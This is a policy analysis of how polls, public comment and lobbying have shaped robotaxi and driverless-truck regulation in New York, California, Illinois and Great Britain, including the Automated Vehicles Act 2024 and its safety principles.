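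The governor dropped the plan before either house had published its response to the budget, so it is hard to know whose support was missing. Karines Reyes, an Assembly member sponsoring a bill to ban robotaxis, said she and her colleagues had not yet met to discuss the proposal, though it had come up in budget hearings. She thought the governor must have been hearing from people outside the legislature. The political strategist Jack O'Donnell called it almost unprecedented for a governor to drop her own initiative at that stage. The plan had at least one influential supporter among legislators from the area it covered, since Jeremy Cooney, who chairs the Senate's transport committee and represents Rochester, regretted the decision.

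Hochul may have counted votes in private and found too few. She may also have wanted to avoid a fight with unions in an election year, or to save her influence for the insurance plan. Fear of losing the election over robotaxis is a weaker explanation. In Siena's January poll she led her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, by 54% to 28%, and her Democratic challenger by 64% to 11% among Democrats.

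Nothing on the public record shows that attitude data changed her mind. Opinion probably mattered through organised opposition from people whose jobs were at stake. Those who might have gained from robotaxis were harder to organise. They include blind passengers with service dogs, whom human drivers sometimes refuse to carry, as Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York has pointed out. Most people who would benefit from a service that doesn't exist yet don't know it, so they rarely write to their representatives. A survey of residents outside the city could have included them.

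### New York after February

New York City let its own pilot expire on 31 March. In *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, Zipper (2026) wrote that the pilot had consisted of eight Waymo cars with a human at the wheel, and that Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not seem eager to revive it. Mamdani had earlier said that policy on automated vehicles should be "focused on the drivers", The Independent reported. The legislature still had before it Reyes's proposed ban and an opposing bill, described in Open Plans' *Robotaxis in NYC*, that would legalise automated vehicles across the state.

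In September a new group called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for robotaxis. It presents itself as a statewide coalition of New Yorkers. Waymo confirmed to Jefferson that it gives the group money, advice and support, and said it does so because a growing number of New Yorkers are excited about the vehicles but have no platform. The group's advisers include a former speaker of the city council and a former head of the DMV, the department that would have run Hochul's pilots.

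The group plans community events, advertising and a website of testimonials. Because the organisers choose which testimonials to publish, even a hundred would not show that robotaxis are popular, though a testimonial can be true and useful, as Stanford's point about service dogs is. By late 2026, companies with an interest in the outcome were backing groups on each side that spoke for ordinary New Yorkers, and no one had published a poll about the February plan among the people it would have affected.

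### California's vote in August 2023

The governor appoints the five members of the California Public Utilities Commission, and the state Senate confirms them. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board.

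The commissioners first listened to more than six hours of public comment. Taxi drivers, union members and many residents spoke against the companies. Supporters included blind people, while some wheelchair users objected that the cars couldn't carry them. The city had also filed formal protests. Its fire department had recorded robotaxis interfering with its work 55 times that year, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine.

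The commission's majority thought that the DMV was mainly responsible for how the cars drive, and that the commission's task was to protect passengers. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favour, acknowledged that the data did not yet allow a comparison with human drivers. Genevieve Shiroma voted against because she first wanted more information about the fire department's problems.

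The fire department's reports were specific and first-hand. But when two agencies divide duties, each can easily treat such evidence as the other's responsibility. The DMV acted only after the vote. On 17 August a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine, and the next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

### Cruise's suspension

On 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the California DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it video of the impact but not of the dragging that followed. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

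The August vote admitted both Waymo and the company that was later suspended, and most of the objectors opposed both. If the commission had simply counted speakers, it would probably have kept both out. Yet Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco in the insurance institute's study, which ran to the end of 2024, and by 2026 far more of the city's voters called self-driving cars a good thing than viewed them negatively. The suspension therefore does not prove that the commission should have followed the objectors.

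Most of the city's complaints had been about cars that stopped and blocked the street, but in this crash a car made the pedestrian's injuries worse by moving when it should have stayed where it was. Opponents were right that the companies needed closer supervision, but no one could have predicted from the number of speakers or the strength of their feelings which company would fail, or how.

### Bills to keep humans in heavy trucks

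California's legislators were more receptive to the unions than the commission was. In 2023 they passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Assembly approved an early version by 69 votes to 4, and the Senate passed the bill by 36 to 2. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that the DMV already had the authority and expertise to regulate the trucks. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2024, and he vetoed that too.

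Both 2023 votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but legislators didn't try to override it, and they have not overridden any governor since about 1980. Members risk little by voting for a popular bill if they expect the governor to stop it. The lopsided votes are therefore weaker evidence of what legislators believed, or thought their constituents wanted, than they appear.

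Supporters of such bills can cite polls, such as the Teamsters' Illinois poll, in which driverless trucks are less popular than driverless cars. This helps explain why the bills concerned trucks. But the disagreement with Newsom was over whether the legislature or the DMV should write the rule. Some people who want a human in every heavy truck today might still prefer a department that can drop the requirement when the evidence changes, while others would want a statute because a department can't drop it. Asking people whether they feel safe near driverless trucks doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

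In 2025 the DMV proposed lifting its own ban on heavy automated trucks, and in August 2026 Teamsters California sued the department over its new regulations, as Chenoweth reported. A court will consider whether the department had the power to make the rules and followed the required procedure. The union's polls will be little help in court, because public hostility to driverless trucks isn't a legal argument.

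### Rules that answer the fire department

Some of what San Francisco's fire department asked for later became law, in a statute that Newsom signed in 2024 and that took effect in July 2026. It lets police officers issue a notice to the manufacturer when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to fine. Companies must also provide a dedicated phone line for emergency services. Fire and police officials can send an electronic message ordering a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its vehicles to comply.

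Different kinds of evidence can contribute to a single clause, such as the two-minute limit. Firefighters could explain how quickly a blocked street became dangerous, and engineers could say how fast a company could redirect its cars. A poll might have shown that residents cared about emergency access, which hardly anyone disputed, but it would not have helped legislators choose two minutes as the limit.

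Cities in California, the state where robotaxis have spread furthest, still can't refuse a robotaxi service. A 2024 bill that would have given them power over the vehicles passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly. Hochul's plan would have given local opinion more weight than California law does, because a company would have needed some form of local support before it could start.

### How a legislature and a commission take in opinion

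Elected politicians can respond to opinion without giving a reason. A governor can drop a plan, or a legislator can vote no, because enough drivers are angry. An appointed commission has to connect its decision to its legal duties and answer the main objections in writing, because a court may review the result. A finding that 45% of residents want robotaxis to be illegal could therefore sway a legislator but be nearly useless to a commissioner. The fire department's log of 55 incidents should be useful to both, but only if someone accepts that the incidents fall within their duties.

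Written reasons are an advantage of the commission's procedure. After the vote, San Francisco knew which arguments the commission had rejected and could ask it to reconsider them. In New York, the public learned only that the plan lacked support. People couldn't tell whether anyone had considered upstate residents, or whether a better safety record, a guarantee for drivers or a smaller pilot would have saved Waymo's plan.

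Politics also influences commissions. Governors choose the commissioners, and people with experience of a new industry have often worked in it, as Reynolds had. A commission can also define its job so narrowly that it excludes reasonable public concerns, such as who should bear the risk of a trial. The legislature should settle those concerns in the statute, before an agency considers any company's application. New York's requirement of local support was an attempt at this, but it would have worked properly only if legislators had defined "local support" themselves.

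### Illinois and Congress

On the day Hochul withdrew her plan, the motorcyclists' group ABATE and the Teamsters publicised their polls in Illinois, as Miller reported. Those polls didn't settle matters there either, and the two bills ABATE supported went back to committee in the spring. In *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public transit*, Malevska (2026) reported in October that lawmakers could revisit a bill to test the vehicles and study their role in public transport. Waymo had begun mapping Chicago in March with a driver at the wheel. If legislators take up the bill, they will need new poll questions, because someone who dislikes driverless taxis may still welcome a driverless shuttle to the railway station.

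Congress had passed neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor the BUILD America 250 Act by late November 2026. Bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. A later federal law could still override New York's requirement of a human behind the wheel, which lies close to the boundary between federal rules on vehicles and state rules on driving. New York's drivers could then lose what they won in February without their opponents having to persuade any state legislators.

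## How opinion entered automated vehicle law in Great Britain

Britain has settled at national level much of what Congress and the American states are still debating. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after a legal review that lasted more than three years and left a detailed public record. Readers can use that record to trace some of the Act's clauses to the evidence for them. The record contains many predictions about what the public would accept, but very little research into public opinion.

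### The Law Commissions' review

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, to design a legal framework for automated vehicles. They consulted three times before publishing a joint report in January 2022.

| Consultation paper | Main subject | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Safety, criminal and civil liability, road rules | 178 |
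| October 2019 | Passenger services with no responsible person on board | 109 |
| December 2020 | A complete regulatory scheme | 117 |

The Commissions also held more than 350 meetings. Their report quotes views on safety from software developers, insurers, road safety charities, a motorcyclists' group and Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's transport.

The government's instructions limited what any of these people could change. The Commissions' role did not include considering whether automation was desirable, and the government kept land use, data protection and cybersecurity for itself. Someone who didn't want driverless cars in Britain at all could therefore respond only on how to regulate them. Land use is one of the subjects Cohen and colleagues wanted researchers to ask the public about.

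### How safe is safe enough

In the third consultation, the Commissions asked which of three safety standards was most appropriate for automated vehicles. They received 89 answers.

| Preferred standard | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 | 27% |
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 | 25% |
| As safe as a human driver who doesn't cause an accident through negligence | 5 | 6% |
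| A variation on these, or another approach | 38 | 43% |

The first two standards are further apart than they may sound, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, drowsy or disqualified.

Several developers preferred the lower standard, because a higher one would delay vehicles that might save lives. Kalra and Groves use their model to make the same case. Supporters of the higher standard often appealed to public opinion. The insurer Direct Line, for example, warned that early accidents could persuade drivers that the vehicles weren't safe and hold back sales for years.

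These were mostly predictions by organisations, and the Commissions' chapter on the safety standard does not itself cite an opinion poll. Its closest thing to attitude data came from Driverless Futures?, the research project behind the survey by Tennant and colleagues. The project told the Commissions that, in some early research, a sizeable proportion of the public wanted self-driving cars to be at least a hundred times as safe as conventional ones. That resembles the strictest standard in the 2019 Chinese study by Liu and colleagues. Tennant and colleagues published the project's own survey in May 2022, four months after the Commissions' report.

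The Commissions also gave reasons for a higher standard that don't depend on polls. Society punishes bad driving, and between 2009 and 2018 courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. Courts can't imprison software, so regulators who required only average safety would have to accept an occasional crash of the kind a drunk driver causes. Automated vehicles could also reduce injuries overall while increasing them for some groups. TfL pointed out that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars.

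The Commissions concluded that the choice between the standards depends on which risks the public will accept, and that this is a political question, so they left it to ministers. They recommended that the transport secretary publish a measurable standard, including a comparison with the harm that human drivers cause in Great Britain. Regulators would use it mainly after the vehicles had built up a crash record on the road.

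Leaving the decision to politicians is sensible because voters can remove them. But if the decision depends on public acceptance, ministers also need evidence of what people will accept, and the Commissions' recommendation didn't include collecting any.

### The standard in the Act

In August 2022 the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and consulted on this "safety ambition". If it had followed the most common answer to the Commissions' question, it would have chosen the standard of an average driver, which led by two responses. The Department for Transport said responses to its own consultation would inform how it developed the legal and safety framework in detail.

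The bill that the government introduced in 2023 required only that automated vehicles improve road safety overall. The House of Lords added a stricter requirement, that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Under the final Act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims to meet this standard and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise have been. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes this statement as central to the Act's regulatory framework.

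Attitude data could plausibly have influenced the choice. The government's proposal came three months after the survey by Tennant and colleagues, in which 58% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving vehicle and 55% said they would be uncomfortable sharing the road with one. The department had also commissioned the public dialogue of 2019. But the Commissions' report shows only that ministers had heard organisations argue that the public would expect a high standard, and it doesn't connect the standard to any measurement of opinion.

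Ministers still have to decide what "careful and competent" means in numbers. One method the Commissions mentioned is to compare the vehicles only with people who are driving legally. Suppose that human drivers in a city injure 100 people per 100 million miles, and that drivers who are drunk, drugged, disqualified or unlicensed cause 20 of these injuries but drive only 2% of the miles. The rate for everyone else is then 80/0.98, or about 82. A vehicle with a rate of 90 would be safer than the average driver but would fail this stricter test. The remaining drivers also include people who speed or look at their phones, so the rate for careful and competent drivers must be lower than 82, but the Act doesn't specify how much lower.

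Ministers have to consult before they finish the principles. The Act's list of consultees covers organisations that represent road users, road safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses, according to Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Consultation gathers arguments and experience but doesn't measure public opinion, so ministers would have to commission a separate survey to do that.

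### Marketing and liability

The limits on marketing are most clearly connected to research on what people think. The Commissions cited a 2018 study by the car safety centre Thatcham Research and two crash-testing programmes as evidence that many drivers were confused about which systems were self-driving. A driver who wrongly believes that a level 2 car can drive itself may stop watching the road.

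The Commissions recommended two criminal offences. One would ban companies from using terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for technology that regulators haven't authorised as self-driving. The other would cover any marketing likely to confuse drivers about whether they need to watch the road, whatever words it used. Parliament adopted both but left ministers to list the protected terms in regulations.

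Carmakers' representatives wanted the second offence to protect only reasonably prudent drivers, who would read the manual. The Commissions rejected this because a confused driver may kill someone else, such as a pedestrian. Instead, they borrowed the test of "likelihood of confusion on the part of the public" from the rules that protect Scotch whisky. Under this test, surveys could still be useful once the law is in force, because they can show whether drivers misunderstand a particular advertisement. The Commissions also thought further research could help decide which other terms to restrict.

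This is a good use of attitude data because the law doesn't depend on what drivers want. Researchers can compare what drivers believe a car can do with what the car can actually do. If many drivers are mistaken, legislators have a reason to act even if those drivers see no need for a law.

The rules on liability have no such connection to public opinion. When an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how it drives but must take over when it clearly requests this in good time. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. For injuries, an earlier Act from 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim first and then lets it try to recover the money from whoever was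 at fault. The Commissions judged the 2018 rules "good enough for now".

In the first consultation, 79% of respondents supported the idea of a user-in-charge, but this figure doesn't measure support among the public. The main argument for the user-in-charge's immunity is fairness, since that person wasn't driving. Public opinion came in as something the reforms might change. In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, the commissioner Nicholas Paines called the review an opportunity to "promote public acceptance" of the vehicles. Stilgoe and Cohen criticise this approach.

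### Disputes over the safety principles

In June 2025 the Department for Transport asked for evidence on how to write and apply the safety principles. It received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). Safety and road user groups sent 11 of these, insurers nine, and companies that develop or manufacture the vehicles seven. The department counted no response from a disability group.

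Some respondents objected that a comparison with human drivers, especially average ones, would set too low a standard. They argued that the public expects more from automated vehicles, as it does from trains and aircraft. Others thought the department relied too heavily on companies' own evidence, and they wanted independent checks. Several wanted Britain to follow forthcoming United Nations rules, so that companies wouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. Some also wanted companies to be required to report near misses, which could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

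The department published percentages for some questions. Asked about its description of how officials might use the principles before a vehicle goes on the road, 45% agreed, 23% disagreed and 32% were neutral. Only 53 people answered, so the 45% represents 24 responses.

The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and consulted on them until 9 September. This time the Department for Transport invited any member of the public to respond and said that no technical expertise was needed. It had also settled part of the dispute over human drivers. *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (Department for Transport, 2026) states that the vehicles must meet a higher standard than the average human driver.

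BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, lists the draft's five themes: control of the vehicle, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Cybersecurity isn't among them, although some respondents had called it critical. The government had already decided in 2025 that cybersecurity didn't need its own principle, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It decided the same about explainability, or whether people can find out why the software acted as it did.

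The final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

### Passenger pilots

The government didn't want to wait that long for robotaxis. In June 2025 it announced that companies could begin small passenger pilots from spring 2026, and that summer it consulted on the permits they would need. Under the Act, a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is TfL. Londoners can therefore lobby TfL, which their elected mayor chairs. New York's plan had left the meaning of "local support" to a state official.

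Progress has been slower than the companies hoped. *Self-driving cars could arrive by September* (Visavadia, 2026) reported in January that Waymo planned to start a fully driverless service in London as early as September. In July, Uber, Lyft and the British company Wayve were still seeking approval to carry passengers in London (London Assembly, *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs*, 2026). By mid-October, a couple of dozen cars were on test runs around the city, all with safety drivers (Wolmar, *London is the big test for driverless cars*, 2026). As December 2026 approached, the public in London therefore had little experience of riding without a driver.

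Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about the technology, objects that central government controls the timetable. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, made a similar complaint and called for more local accountability in an October report, announced in its *DfT v TfL* (2026). TfL's power of consent partly addresses this complaint, because TfL can refuse a taxi-like service, but it can't decide when the national scheme opens or how safe the cars must be.

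### British opinion in 2026

The Assembly's transport committee had already commissioned a poll. YouGov questioned 1,053 adults in London between 12 and 19 June. *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), from the Greater London Authority (GLA), the capital's regional government, reports that 42% opposed the use of robotaxis in the city, 29% supported it, and 29% took neither side or didn't know. In a random sample of that size with a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the lead would be about six points, so the opponents' 13-point lead is probably real.

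The poll also asked people to choose up to three main concerns.

| Concern | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's response to unexpected situations | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New technology, not yet fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Cybersecurity | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy | 7% |
| Congestion | 6% |

Because people could choose no more than three concerns, their answers are more useful than those from a survey that lets them agree with every worry listed. Only 7% of Londoners put privacy among their main concerns, although just 17% trusted robotaxi companies with their personal data. A minister who saw only the trust figure might take it as a demand for privacy rules and give the subject too much weight.

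One theme of the draft safety principles, noticing and reacting to hazards, closely matches the most common concern in the YouGov poll. But the poll can't have influenced the draft, which the government published while YouGov was still collecting answers. The two presumably match because engineers and passengers both see that a car must cope with surprises.

National polls show similar caution. Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) reports a March poll of 2,050 UK adults, conducted for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport. It found that 33% saw no benefits in driverless cars. The figure was 50% among people aged 65 and over and 18% among those aged 18 to 34. But 52% of all adults could name at least one benefit, most often fewer drunk or dangerous drivers. When asked about taxis, 71% preferred one with a human driver and 8% a driverless one.

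People in the West Midlands were the most willing to take a driverless car home after a night out, at 42%, compared with 37% in London. Opinium suggests that local trials may explain this. But if its sample matched the population, it included only about 180 people from the West Midlands and 270 from London, and chance could easily produce a five-point difference between groups that small.

In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. In 2021, Tennant and colleagues found 58% uncomfortable about riding in one, but they offered a middle answer, which many people chose. The two figures can be compared to judge whether opinion has hardened only if YouGov asked its question in the same way. Across the five surveys by Tennant and colleagues, comfort rose slightly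 between 2016 and 2018/19 and then fell by 2021.

Londoners' unease may not be permanent. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most are uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Most would also be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. Londoners have used the Docklands Light Railway, whose trains normally run without a driver, since 1987. They may trust automated trains because they are used to them, or because trains on rails don't encounter cyclists.

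### What a minister could change

Public opinion can properly affect the conditions of a passenger permit. *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis* (Highways News, 2026) reports a March survey of 1,540 people in Great Britain, in which 70% thought robotaxis must be fully accessible, with wheelchair ramps and audio and visual guidance. Under the Act, ministers must already consider what they would learn from a pilot about serving older and disabled passengers. A minister could go further and require some accessible vehicles from the first day. The survey doesn't show how many would be enough, or whether people would still want them if fares rose. No disability group was among the respondents of 2025, so the minister should ask such groups directly.

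The same survey found that 42% opposed fares that rise with demand and 18% supported them. That is a reason to consider capping fares during the pilot, but about 40% took neither side, and a cap could leave people unable to get a car at busy times. The minister would need to repeat the question with that drawback stated.

The London poll gives ministers a reason to keep the first fleets small and to publish how the cars respond to fire engines, roadworks and other surprises. TfL could also consider the poll before deciding whether to consent. But a minister who cited the 42% as the reason for refusing to authorise a car that met the legal standard could expect the company to go to court.

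The safety standard leaves less room for public opinion. Ministers can't lower it below that of a careful and competent driver without changing the Act, even if a poll showed that people would accept less. They can set it higher, and public unease is a fair reason to consider doing so, but they can't derive a number of injuries per mile from the finding that 73% are uneasy. That figure may include people whom a strict standard would satisfy as well as people whom no standard would.

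A better question would separate these groups. The London pollsters asked about robotaxis "in principle" and did not mention the authorisation the cars would need. Before it sends the principles to Parliament in 2027, the department could explain that requirement to Londoners in a new poll and ask whether they would allow the cars now, only once the cars had proved safer than careful human drivers, or never.
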